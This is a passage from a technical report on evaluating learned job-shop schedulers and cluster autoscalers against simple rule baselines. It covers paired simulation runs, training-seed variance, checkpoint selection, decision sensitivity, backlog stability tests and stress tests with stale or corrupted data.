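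That last figure overstates the learned scheduler's weakness, because CP3 also chose each job's machine, while a fixed rule made that choice for AlphaGo Zero. Rînciog recommends letting the learned scheduler choose machines too in future tests. Monte Carlo tree search is a fairer comparison because it used the same fixed rule, and its schedules were 1.3% shorter than AlphaGo Zero's. A test plan should state what each controller may decide and what information it has.

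The plan should also state how long a solver may take. The slowest method in the table needed about six seconds per decision, which would be fast enough for many factories but far too slow for a cluster that places thousands of tasks a second. A learned scheduler is not always faster. On the simpler job shop, AlphaGo Zero took 87 seconds to produce a whole schedule, while CP3 took 15.

After each simulated day, Liu and colleagues gave a solver the true length of every operation and the arrival time of every emergency, and had it compute the best schedule in hindsight. Comparing the scheduler's results with this schedule shows how much room for improvement there was. Failing to match it isn't a defect, because no real scheduler could have this information in advance.

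Random choice is a useful baseline for a similar reason. In Rînciog's flexible job shop, picking at random gave makespans 21% longer than the best simple rule did. In the other job shop, the gap between the best and worst methods was only about 0.3%, with random choice in the middle, because too little work was arriving for the order to matter much. If a learned scheduler ties with the present controller in such a test, the tester has learned almost nothing and needs a busier workload.

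### Six learning algorithms against one simple rule

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a careful comparison of this kind using a benchmark called RLScale-Bench. The benchmark covers autoscaling, where a controller decides how many identical copies of an online service to run as traffic changes. Autoscaling is simpler than ordering jobs, but it involves the same trade-off between cost and delay.

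The baseline is the standard autoscaling rule in Kubernetes, a system for running services on clusters. The rule multiplies the number of copies of a service by processor use divided by 70%, then rounds up. If five copies are running at 84%, it increases them to six. Zhang and colleagues call the rule calibrated because its settings, including the default 70% target, match those of real deployments. They did not search for the best settings, so a tuned rule might have done better still.

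The experiment compared six standard learning algorithms, all trained with the same reward, network size and number of training steps. Each was trained on one randomly drifting workload and tested on six, including steady traffic, random bursts and a sudden threefold spike. The six algorithms, the rule and a random controller were each tested on every workload with five seeds, for a total of 240 test runs.

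The table shows results for the rule and the six algorithms. A violation is a time step in which responses are too slow or there are too many errors.

| Controller | Cost on bursty traffic, relative to the rule | Violations, bursty | Violations, sudden spike | Violations, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1.00 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 10.8 |
| PPO | 1.24 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 12.6 |
| DQN | 1.16 | 17.4 | 32.5 | 31.2 |
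| A2C | 1.52 | 12.4 | 23.3 | 12.9 |
| SAC | 1.48 | 8.1 | 18.9 | 1.9 |
| TD3 | 2.08 | 75.0 | 180.0 | 475.2 |
| DDPG | 0.44 | 125.0 | 300.0 | 791.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rule was cheapest on all six workloads. The main exception to its success was bursty traffic, where PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at 24% higher cost, and three other algorithms also had fewer violations. Whether PPO's result is better depends on how much a violation costs the site, which the operators should decide before they see the figures.

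On the sudden spike, the rule had 15.0 violations and the best agent had 18.9, with a standard deviation of 24.6 across seeds. These results don't support the further claim in the paper's summary that the best agents beat the rule on the spike. SAC's advantage on drifting traffic is clearer, though it was trained on that workload.

DDPG shows why the plan needs a criterion for disqualifying controllers. It always ran a single copy of the service, so it was by far the cheapest. Zhang and colleagues ranked only controllers with fewer than 100 violations on average, which excluded DDPG. But on steady traffic alone, DDPG cost half as much as the rule-based controller and had less than one violation, so "cheapest on all six" depends on excluding it for its violations on other traffic. Excluding it is sensible because no site has only steady traffic. But if a tester decided to do so after seeing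 the results, readers would have reason to wonder what else the tester had adjusted.

DDPG's training failed, although the resulting policy looks like reward hacking, because the policy did badly on its own reward. The reward deducts 0.01 for each copy and 1 for each violation, so a step with one copy and a violation scores −1.01, while a step with ten copies and no violation scores −0.10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the conversion of DDPG's continuous output into whole numbers of copies, and possibly to too little training.

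The benchmark's agents trained for only 50,000 steps, which may have held them back. Its simulator calculates processor use directly from the traffic per copy, so the rule works from an unusually clean signal. Some violation counts are far higher than 240, the number of steps each test is supposed to last, so the ratios between controllers are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers. Even so, the results are good evidence that an ordinary rule with sensible settings is hard to beat. Zhang and colleagues recommend documenting how the baseline was tuned as carefully as the learning algorithm.

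### How many runs to make

Simulated weeks differ, and a scheduler may look good because its weeks were easy. The usual remedy is to give both schedulers the same weeks and compare them week by week. If X and Y are their total tardiness in the same week, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

The last term measures the benefit of pairing. A week with many breakdowns tends to raise both X and Y, so the covariance is positive and much of the luck cancels out. If X and Y come from separate weeks, the covariance is zero.

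Suppose each scheduler's tardiness has a standard deviation of 10 hours, and the tester wants to estimate the average difference between them to within 2 hours, with 95% confidence. The number of weeks needed is (1.96/2)² times the variance of the difference.

| Correlation between X and Y | Variance of the difference | Weeks needed for each scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.68 | 64 | 62 |
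| 0 (separate weeks) | 200 | 193 |
| −0.3 | 260 | 250 |

At a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the number of simulated weeks needed from 386 to 40. The exact requirement is slightly higher, at 22 pairs (44 weeks), because the tester also has to estimate the standard deviation from so few runs.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) reports that r paired runs estimate a difference as precisely as r/(1 − ρ) separate ones, where ρ is the correlation and both standard deviations are equal. In a simulated economy with and without a basic income, Sharma measured correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the estimated effect was −0.039. Treating the 44 runs as separate gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, while pairing them gave −0.052 to −0.027. Results from two schedulers may be less closely correlated than those from two tax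 policies, so the tester can estimate the correlation in a short pilot with its own seeds and then fix the number of runs for the real test.

Using the same seed for both schedulers does not guarantee that they face the same simulated week. Many simulators draw random numbers as they need them. Once the schedulers make different decisions, the number that set the length of job 40 in one run may determine whether a machine breaks down in the other. Rinciog and Meyer therefore require each random number to be used for the same thing in every run. The simplest way to do this is to draw all arrivals, durations and breakdowns before the run starts. In Rinciog's review, 44 papers had random events, and only one even partly met this standard.

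Pairing can also help less than expected even when the draws match. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of paired runs in training language-model agents, points out that the same draw can have different consequences under different policies. A breakdown at hour 5 may stop an urgent job under one scheduler and hit an idle machine under the other. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (1992) notes that the technique works well in a broad range of models but is guaranteed to help in only a limited class. If the paired results are negatively correlated in the pilot, separate weeks are the better choice.

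The interval has to be narrow enough for the pass mark. With the example limit of 1 hour of extra mean tardiness, an estimate of 0 ± 2 hours can't show whether the learned scheduler meets the limit, because it might be 2 hours worse. The plan should require the whole interval to lie below the limit. It should also forbid adding runs one at a time until the interval does, since repeated checking makes a pass by chance more likely. These rules apply to a single trained policy. The next section covers the spread between policies from different training seeds.

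### When no run fails

Twenty pairs may be enough to compare averages, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a run fails if any job waits more than twelve hours, and no run fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 20 clean runs, the limit is about 14%. Showing that fewer than one run in a thousand fails takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

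Allowing one per cent of runs to fail may still be too lenient. If each run simulates a week, that rate means roughly one failure every two years at one site, or about one a week across a hundred sites.

The runs also have to be independent. One 300-day simulation doesn't count as 300 runs, because each day starts with the previous day's backlog. If the designers retrain the policy after a failure, the new version needs new seeds, since they may have adjusted it until it passed on the old ones.

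The limit applies only to the conditions in the simulation. If the simulator never produces a power cut or a week with twice the usual orders, 300 clean runs, or even 300,000, give no estimate of how often the scheduler would fail in either.

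## Measuring whether the policy is stable

Simulating thousands of weeks with one trained policy can measure its performance very precisely, but it doesn't show whether another training run would produce an equally good policy or how easily a small data error would change the policy's choices. If every week starts with an empty shop, it also can't show a backlog that grows slowly. Testers therefore measure the stability of training, decisions and long-run operation separately.

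### Repeating the training

The tester trains the scheduler several times, changing only the seed, then runs every resulting policy on the same new problems. *PORL* (2026), a study of job-shop schedulers that learn from recorded data, does this with five training seeds and 100 test problems generated from other seeds.

A common mistake is to count test runs as if they were training runs. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* uses the same 100 seeds for every scheduler's arrivals and breakdowns, which makes the comparison fair. But if one policy runs with all 100 seeds, the spread in results only shows how its performance varies with the simulated conditions, and another training run could produce a much worse policy.

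Cunha and Chaimowicz (2021), in *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents*, tested each of their cluster schedulers in a thousand trials. They then ran their best agent on other simulated clusters without retraining it, and it beat agents trained for those clusters in 80% of the scenarios. The trials measure that agent's slowdown precisely, but it is only one agent, picked because it had done well, and another training run might not produce one as good.

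Suppose twelve training runs produce policies with these mean tardiness figures, in hours: 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.3, 8.2 and 12.6.

| Summary | Runs included | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | All twelve | 5.5 |
| Interquartile mean | The middle six | 4.6 |
| Average of the worst quarter | The worst three | 8.7 |

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean for comparing learning algorithms. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples of the runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. The median score, a common measure at the time, was still very uncertain with 50 runs, while the interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals.

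The interquartile mean helps a designer judge whether a change to the training method worked, because a single outlier run can't determine the result. But it is a poor acceptance test for a site, because it leaves out the two policies that nobody would want to install.

For those, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. For a score X where higher is better,

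CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the score that a fraction α of the runs fall at or below. Higher tardiness is worse, so the tester averages the other end of the distribution. With α = 25%, that gives the 8.7 hours in the table.

An algorithm's typical performance is a poor guide to its reliability. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated control tasks. SAC and TD3, which also appeared in the autoscaling benchmark, had the best median performance. During training, SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure. After training, both were relatively unreliable across repeated runs of the same policy.

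### How many training runs are enough

A bootstrap puts an interval around the interquartile mean. A program draws twelve results at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the draw. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of these means form the interval. If the test covers several kinds of workload, the program draws separately within each kind.

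Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals were reliable from about ten runs but too narrow with three. *BOLT* (2026), a paper on scheduling flexible job shops with transport vehicles, uses three seeds. That is too few because resampling three results with replacement can produce only ten different samples, ignoring order, whereas ten results can produce more than 92,000.

BOLT's main significance tests averaged the three seeds for each problem, so they measured only the variation between problems. A second analysis drew training seeds first and then problems. Of the 23 main comparisons, 18 had intervals that excluded zero in this analysis, and in 20 every seed favoured the same method as the average. Most of the findings therefore still hold when variation between seeds is included, but five are less certain than the main tests suggest.

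*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how much the 95% interval around the mean narrows as seeds are added. Averaged over its tasks, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about ±5% on the easiest tasks to ±30% on the hardest.

Addad's scheduling results fit this pattern. On the shops with ten jobs, five machines and exact processing times, the usual formula for five seeds gives an interval of about 19% either side of the average cost. The standard deviation across seeds fell from 15.3% of the mean to 6.9% when processing times were uncertain by up to 30%, but five seeds are too few to establish that uncertain durations make training steadier. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which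 is 9% to 44% of the mean with exact times and 4% to 20% with uncertain times.

Xiao and colleagues report less than 1% variation across their seeds. On the larger synthetic problems described earlier, though, three seeds differed by about 2% in makespan. Any report of seed variation therefore needs to include the problem size.

Training with only a handful of seeds can also miss an occasional bad run. If one training run in six goes badly, the chance that five runs are all good is (5/6)⁵, or 40%. Publishing the seeds doesn't help, because a different seed could still give a bad policy. Even rerunning the same seed may give one. Agarwal and colleagues repeated 100 runs with identical seeds on graphics processors and found little correlation between the two sets of scores.

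How much this matters depends on whether the site plans to retrain. If it installs one policy and keeps it, the tester can examine that policy directly, and the other eleven are mainly useful for judging the method. If it retrains every few months, each new policy is another draw from the same distribution, and the worst quarter of the twelve policies is a reasonable guide to what the site may eventually get.

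### When further training makes the policy worse

Training programs save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training, and the last one is not always the best. Gabel and Riedmiller studied this in a simulated shop with three machines in *Reducing Policy Degradation in Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (2006). A learning agent ran one machine, fixed dispatching rules ran the other two, and the goal was low total tardiness. The agent used a neural network to estimate the future cost of each available job and picked the job with the lowest estimate.

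Tardiness fell and then rose, although the training error kept falling. This error measures how inconsistent the network's cost estimates are from one step to the next. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because tardiness also rose on the scheduling problems used for training.

The agent's choices can get worse even as the error in its estimates falls, because it acts only on the order of the estimates. Suppose two jobs have true costs of 10 and 10.5. A network that estimates 12 and 12.5 is off by 2 on each but picks the right job. After more training, it might estimate 10.4 and 10.3, which are off by only 0.4 and 0.2, and pick the wrong one.

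Training can also alternate between policies. Each set of estimates determines a policy, and learning under that policy moves the estimates toward new values. If the new values lead to a different policy, further learning may move the estimates back.

Gabel and Riedmiller compared policies trained for between 1,000 and 40,000 episodes, using four pairs of fixed rules for the other machines. The worst tardiness was 14% to 49% higher than the best, depending on the pair. They then checked the order of the estimates during training and kept the network with the fewest ranking errors, which narrowed the range to between 11% and 16%.

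The problem still occurs with newer methods. *Variational Approach for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) reports persistent instability and spikes in the training curve of its baseline, which, unlike the paper's own method, does not build a compact representation of the scheduling problem before learning.

Chan and colleagues measure stability with drawdown, the gap between the current result and the best one so far. If mean tardiness at successive checkpoints is 9, 6, 5, 7 and 8 hours, the drawdown at the last checkpoint is 3 hours. The tester has to evaluate every training run equally often, because frequent checks are more likely to catch a brief improvement, which makes the later decline look larger.

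If you test all the checkpoints and keep the best, its score will make it look better than it is. Suppose twenty checkpoints all have a true mean tardiness of 6 hours, and each test result has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half an hour. The best of the twenty will score about 5.1 hours on average, purely by luck. Testing them all on the same simulated weeks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

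The tester therefore needs three separate sets of problems: one for training, one for choosing the checkpoint and one for the final result. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. The published score for an algorithm called CURL was its maximum over several evaluations, while the score for its rival DER was taken at the end of training, and CURL appeared to be better. When DER was scored the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result.

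### How easily a decision changes

To measure how sensitive the policy's decisions are to its input, the tester saves several thousand decision points from simulated runs. A program then changes the input at each point slightly, for example by adding a random error of up to 5% to every duration, and runs the policy again. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change.

In the three-job shop from the start of the report, job 3 wrongly goes first if the data overstate its remaining work by more than about 17 minutes, or 3.2%. This never happens when the error is drawn uniformly from ±2%, but it happens 18% of the time when the error is drawn from ±5%. Because the rate can jump like this, the tester should measure it at several error sizes, including the size found in the site's own data.

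Each test has to start from the saved situation. If the simulation continues after a flip, the two runs soon have different jobs in different places, and their later choices are no longer comparable. A separate pair of full runs, one with the data errors and one without, can measure how much the flips increase tardiness.

Some flips are harmless. Two waiting jobs may be identical, or a policy that chooses at random may give different answers to the same input, so the tester first measures the flip rate with no error. If the policy selects dispatching rules, the tester should count changes in the chosen job rather than changes in the rule. Lassoued and colleagues point out that different rules often pick the same job, and switching between them then has no effect on the shop floor.

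Testers should also run the same test on the site's current controller, because a flip rate is only meaningful next to a baseline. In the small shop, the "shortest next operation" rule compares two hours with five, so a 5% error would never flip its decision. If a learned policy flips on one decision in ten and the current rule on one in a hundred, the operators can decide whether the learned policy's better average is worth the extra sensitivity.

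### Counting schedule churn

Some schedulers publish a plan and then revise it, and makespan doesn't measure the disruption the revisions cause. *SLAB* (2026), a study of factories that build modules for prefabricated buildings, counts one change when an operation moves to another station and another when its start time moves by more than an hour, so an operation that does both counts twice.

The study compares its learned planner with a solver that minimises makespan plus a penalty of w hours per change. With w set to 0.5, the solver moves operations only if this shortens the makespan by at least half an hour per change.

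| Event | Changes by the solver | Changes by the learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | 6.8 | 401.5 |
| Required wait between operations doubles | 29.5 | 273.8 |

After the breakdown, the solver's makespan rose by 0.1% and the learned planner's by 0.2%, so the two look equal on makespan alone. The learned planner was faster, though, taking about half a second compared with up to 30 seconds for the solver. The solver also had an advantage because its objective penalises changes. When the wait doubled, making fewer changes did lengthen the solver's makespan somewhat on the larger problems.

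The tester should add up the changes over every revision. If an operation moves from machine 1 to machine 2 and back, comparing the first and last plans shows no change, although the crew has moved twice. The count should exclude new jobs and operations that no scheduler could have left in place, such as those on a machine that has just broken down. The tester should also check the one-hour threshold, because a scheduler could shift every start by 50 minutes without any of the shifts counting as churn.

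### How often to let the scheduler switch rules

A scheduler that decides only when a machine becomes free has no plan to revise, but it may keep switching between dispatching rules. The five-step commitment that Lassoued and colleagues used, described earlier, limits this switching. They compared it with switching at every step and with keeping one rule for the whole schedule. The last column below leaves out one of the eight benchmark problems, which has 50 jobs and 20 machines.

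| Agent may change its rule | Average makespan, all eight problems | Average makespan, seven problems |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 2,915 | 2,801 |
| Every five steps | 2,860 | 2,779 |
| Never | 2,908 | 2,813 |

Five-step commitment is best in both columns, but its lead over switching at every step shrinks from 1.9% to 0.8% when one problem is omitted. Switching at every step does slightly worse than a single rule when that problem is included, but slightly better when it is left out. It also beat five-step commitment on two of the eight problems, though one of these differences was only two time units.

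Lassoued and colleagues tested one problem of each size and did not report the spread across training seeds, so a difference of 1% or 2% could be luck. They also did not report how often the agents changed rules. They attribute the gain partly to easier learning, since committing to a rule for five steps leaves a fifth as many decisions to learn from. The experiment is a reason to try a commitment period and measure the result, but five steps may not be the right number for another site.

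### Testing the slope of the backlog

Suppose 0.90 jobs arrive per hour at a machine that takes one hour to process each one. The machine can keep up if setup changes add less than 6 minutes and 40 seconds per job. If the policy alternates between job types so often that setups average nearly 11 minutes per job, capacity falls to 0.85 jobs per hour. The backlog then grows by 0.05 jobs per hour, or 1.2 jobs in a day and 36 in 30 days.

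A one-day test can't detect this growth in the backlog. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals are random and processing times vary widely, the change in backlog over a day has a standard deviation of about 6.5 jobs. Longer runs help because the expected growth is proportional to time, while the noise increases only with the square root of time. But even after 30 days the standard deviation is 35 jobs, and about one run in six would end with no growth. Averaging twenty independent 30-day runs gives roughly 36 ± 17 jobs, which is clear evidence that the policy can't keep up.

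The tester discards the start of each run, calculates the slope of the backlog over the rest, and uses the spread of slopes between runs to get an interval for the average slope. The policy passes if the whole interval lies below a growth rate fixed in advance. Fitting a line to a single run and using the standard error from ordinary statistics software is a mistake, because that calculation treats each hour's backlog as independent when it is nearly the same as the previous hour's.

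Discarding the start of a run matters because even a stable queue grows from empty to its normal level. In the same simple model, a machine with a capacity of 0.85 jobs per hour and arrivals of 0.84 has an average of 0.84/(0.85 − 0.84) = 84 jobs in the system, and would take more than a year to approach that number from empty. No practical run is long enough to distinguish such a policy from an unstable one. The operators probably wouldn't want either, so setting a limit on growth is more useful than trying to classify the policy as stable or unstable.

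Simulators can hide a growing backlog. Many training programs reset the shop after a fixed time, as Cunha and Chaimowicz did after 100 steps. Others limit the length of a queue and drop any further arrivals, so the backlog levels off while the number of lost jobs keeps growing uncounted. Cunha and Chaimowicz also describe a common design in which the scheduler's input leaves out jobs beyond a certain number, so the agent has no information about how much longer the queue is.

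### What guarantees for unbounded queues assume

Queueing theory has a formal definition. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, call a policy stable if its long-run average cost is finite. If the cost at each step is the total backlog B(t), this means

lim (1/T) Σ E[B(t)] < ∞ as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over the first T steps. The policy that minimises the average backlog must be stable whenever any policy is, so one might expect training on that objective to produce a stable policy.

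In experiments where agents learned on a running system that never reset, those trained with the standard algorithm PPO on the ordinary cost were unstable in every test. In one queueing network, a server had to choose between two queues, and the agent sent it to an empty queue in about 40% of its choices. Chance makes such mistakes hard to recognise, because a good choice appears to have had no effect if another job arrives just as the server finishes one. As the queues grow, the agent's neural network also has to evaluate backlogs far longer than any it has learned from.

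*On the instability of local learning algorithms* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, can fail to keep the queues stable in a simple two-queue model, even though always choosing one particular action out of the two would keep them stable.

These results concern agents that learn while the queues grow. A policy trained in a simulator with resets and then frozen may behave better. Still, the results show that rewarding short queues does not remove the need for the slope test.

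Pavse and colleagues made learning more stable by compressing large queue lengths in the agent's input and adding ℓ(s′) − ℓ(s) to the cost. Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and ℓ might be the sum of the squared queue lengths. They prove that the added term doesn't change the best policy, provided that the expected value of ℓ stays bounded under every optimal policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a stable policy, and at one very high load every method they tried was unstable.

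Another approach is to use the learned policy only while queues are short. Liu, Xie and Modiano (2020), in *RL-QN*, switch to a simple policy already known to reduce long queues, such as serving the longest queue first, once the backlog passes a threshold U. They prove that after enough learning, the gap between the average backlog and the lowest possible average shrinks almost exponentially as U grows. In a simulation with two queues, the average backlog was 2.38 jobs with U = 5 and 2.24 with U = 10, and raising U to 20 did not reduce it further.

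The proof has four main assumptions:

- The fallback policy reduces long queues on average.
- So does the best policy for a version of the system with capped queues.
- The capped system can move between any two backlogs in an average time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the distance between them.
- Small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change which policy is best.

The model also assumes that the next backlog depends only on the present one and the action taken. A factory with shifts, due dates and tool changes meets this assumption only if the state includes the time, the due dates and the current tools. Ten queues capped at ten jobs each already have about 26 billion possible states, and adding these variables makes the calculation even larger.

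The first assumption could fail in the setup example. Serving the longest queue might make the machine change tools constantly, and the fallback would then make the backlog grow instead of reducing it. *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (2026) uses a similar guard, and its guarantee holds only if the load is strictly within what some policy could sustain. A tester can check a guard by starting simulations with a backlog well above the threshold and measuring whether the backlog falls.

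*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives a stability theorem from a finite number of simulated runs of finite length. The theorem holds only with a certain probability, and the slope test gives no stronger guarantee.

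## Stress tests with stale data, changed workloads and searched-for failures

A policy that is stable in ordinary simulated weeks may schedule badly when its data arrive late or two machines break down together. A stress test adds such a disturbance to the simulation and measures how much worse the schedule becomes. If the tester doesn't know which disturbance to try, a program can search for conditions that make the policy fail.

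### Designing a disturbance

"Noisy data" is too vague for a test plan. The plan should name each disturbance exactly and take its size from the site's records.

| Disturbance | Change to the simulation | Record that gives its size |
|---|---|---|
| Observation lag | The scheduler receives the state of the shop as it was some time ago | Time of each event, and the time it entered the database |
| Heavy-tailed job sizes | A few jobs take far longer than the rest | Actual processing times, including the longest |
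| Breakdowns | Machines stop without warning | Maintenance log |
| Rush orders | Urgent jobs arrive at short notice | Order dates and due dates |
| Corrupted readings | Some durations, counts or due dates are wrong | Original entries and their later corrections |

Stress tests that use average values are usually too mild. If the data are typically one minute old but ten minutes old at shift changes, a test with a one-minute lag doesn't show how the scheduler behaves at shift changes. It is better to test several lags: zero, the median, the 95th percentile, and one longer than any on record. The run with no lag checks that the modified simulator still reproduces the ordinary results. The tester should also scale the same random errors from one level to the next. If one level overstates job 40's duration by 2%, a level twice as large should overstate it by 4%, not draw a new error.

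A change in job sizes should leave the average alone. Suppose the average job takes one hour. Under the exponential distribution, a common choice in simple simulators, about one job in 22,000 takes more than ten hours. A heavy-tailed alternative is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a job takes longer than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the shortest possible job. With α = 1.5 the average is 3m, so m is 20 minutes, and about one job in 164 takes more than ten hours. If the average had risen too, a bad result could come from the long jobs or simply from the extra work. This distribution has infinite variance, so the earlier formula for the number of runs no longer applies, and one enormous job can decide the average of a whole test. Capping sizes at the longest job the site would accept avoids this.

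The baseline controller has to be tested under the same disturbance, since a late database affects every controller that reads it. Let Δ be the baseline's tardiness minus the learned scheduler's in the same simulated week, so that a positive Δ favours the learned scheduler. Suppose the learned scheduler averages 4 hours late in normal conditions and 9 with stale data, while the baseline averages 6 and 10. The average Δ then falls from 2 hours to 1. The learned scheduler is still the better choice with stale data, although the lag increased its tardiness more. If the operators' limit is 8 hours, however, both controllers exceed it when the data is stale.

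### Nine predictions about three learned systems

Khilji and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether production conditions explain why learned controllers have not been deployed. They tested three influential systems: Decima, DeepRM, and an autoscaler that Rossi and colleagues published in 2019. DeepRM, published in 2016, decides which waiting job to start next on a cluster. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes its input as the resources in use, a short queue of jobs, and a count of the jobs behind that queue.

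Before running any disturbed simulation, Khilji and colleagues wrote down nine predictions, one for each system under each of three disturbances. They expected stale data, heavier-tailed workloads and corrupted input to harm the learned controllers more than the conventional ones supplied with their simulators. They compared DeepRM with a rule that packs jobs into free capacity, Decima with a scheduler that divides the machines among jobs and never reallocates them, and Rossi's autoscaler with a simple threshold rule.

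They based the size of each change on published data where they could. The lag for Rossi's autoscaler was ten seconds, based on the 95th percentile of delays in Google's cluster monitoring. Job sizes for DeepRM and the autoscaler followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, which matches a Google workload. They shifted Decima's workload toward the larger jobs in a production record from Alibaba.

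The corrupted input was deliberately harmful. For DeepRM and Decima, a program calculated which direction of change in each input number would most alter the policy's choice, then moved the number by ε = 0.05 in that direction. This is a harsher test than random errors of the same size. Only the learned controllers, not the conventional ones, received the corrupted input.

Each comparison used 30 paired runs. To test whether an average difference could be due to chance, a program randomly flipped the signs of the 30 differences 100,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as large. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would have up to a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so Khilji and colleagues used a stricter threshold that keeps the overall chance at 5%.

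The table shows the average Δ, which is positive when the learned controller did better. The measures are mean slowdown for DeepRM, total cost for the autoscaler and mean job completion time for Decima. The third row is a later comparison with a stronger baseline.

| Comparison | Normal | Stale data | Heavy tail | Corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM against packing rule | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
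| Rossi's autoscaler against threshold rule | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Rossi's autoscaler against Kubernetes rule | −31.6 | +23.0 | −52.4 | −36.8 |
| Decima against fixed division | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held were for Rossi's autoscaler, with heavy-tailed work and with corrupted input, where the threshold rule was already cheaper in normal conditions.

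A prediction counted as confirmed if Δ was negative under the disturbance, which doesn't quite show that the disturbance hurt the learned controller more. DeepRM's lead was slightly smaller with corrupted input than in normal conditions, but the prediction counted as refuted because DeepRM was still ahead. The count of seven is therefore less informative than the changes along each row.

### When the baseline collapses

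Khilji and colleagues reject these results as evidence that learned controllers cope well with stale data, mainly because of how the conventional controllers behaved.

The threshold rule adds servers when use is high and removes them when use is low. With a ten-second lag, it keeps adding servers after it already has enough, because the data still show an overload. It then removes too many because the data are again out of date. In the simulation, it swung between its minimum and maximum number of servers, and the load repeatedly reached about three times capacity. The 965-unit advantage of Rossi's autoscaler comes mostly from these swings.

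Khilji and colleagues repeated the test with an equivalent of the Kubernetes autoscaling rule described earlier. It targeted 50% use, ignored deviations within 10%, and waited 300 seconds before removing servers. The rule did not oscillate, and the advantage fell from 965 units to 23. Across eight settings of this rule, the advantage never exceeded 62 units, and with a target of 60% or more, the Kubernetes rule had the advantage even with stale data.

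The strongest baseline in one set of conditions can be much weaker in another, so a practical test runs several baselines at every level of every disturbance. In the table, the threshold rule was the strongest baseline in normal conditions, with a cost about 54 units lower than the Kubernetes rule's, but with stale data its cost was about 942 units higher. *RLScheduler* (2019) found a similar reversal between workloads. With backfilling, shortest-job-first had the lowest average slowdown of the schedulers tested on one job log, at 92, and the highest on another, at 2,168.

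DeepRM's result depended on how the test software handled decisions that were based on old data and could not be carried out. The software treated them as decisions to do nothing, so the packing rule did nothing in 68.6% of the disturbed steps. When the software instead started the first job that fitted, DeepRM's advantage shrank by 63%, but DeepRM was still ahead. A tester needs to decide what a real site would do with an impossible instruction before measuring how much such instructions hurt performance.

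Decima's result is harder to dismiss, because Decima also beat a baseline that Khilji and colleagues added and considered stronger, a scheduler that favours the job with the least remaining work. But Decima's margins over the new baseline were larger than over the old one in all three disturbed conditions, which suggests that the new baseline was weaker on these workloads. Khilji and colleagues also could not check the 21% improvement that Decima's designers reported on a real 25-machine cluster, because the released software includes neither that cluster nor the tuned rules used there.

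### Verdicts that depend on the size of the lag or the mode of testing

At the main lag setting, Decima beat the fixed division of machines in all 30 runs, by 24% to 40%. At a quarter of that setting, the fixed division did better in 24 of the 30 runs, so testing only one of the two settings would have given a misleadingly clear result.

It isn't clear why a smaller lag should be worse for Decima. Khilji and colleagues found no rounding error in the code that generates the lags. But they drew new random lags at each size, so the results don't form a smooth curve, and part of the reversal could come from the particular draws. Scaling one set of draws, as suggested above, would help to separate the effect of lag size from the effect of the draws.

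The heavy-tail result for Decima was fragile in another way. Decima did better on average but won only 16 of the 30 runs, and a few extreme runs accounted for most of the average. A tester who reports the number of runs won alongside the mean would notice this.

Rossi's autoscaler normally keeps learning while it runs, but Khilji and colleagues also tested a frozen copy that had stopped learning. With a ten-second lag, the frozen copy's cost was 234 units higher than the threshold rule's, whereas the learning version's was 965 lower. Lag alone can't explain the gap between the two versions, since the frozen copy's cost was already 609 units in normal conditions, compared with 204 for the learning version. If a site's operators plan to switch learning off before installation, only tests of the frozen policy apply to them.

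### A cost that hid 1,500 reconfigurations

The cost function for Rossi's autoscaler gives a weight of 0.90 to keeping response times within limits, 0.09 to resources and 0.01 to reconfigurations. In normal conditions, the learned controller made about 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. At 0.01 each, those 1,500 reconfigurations add only about 15 units to the cost.

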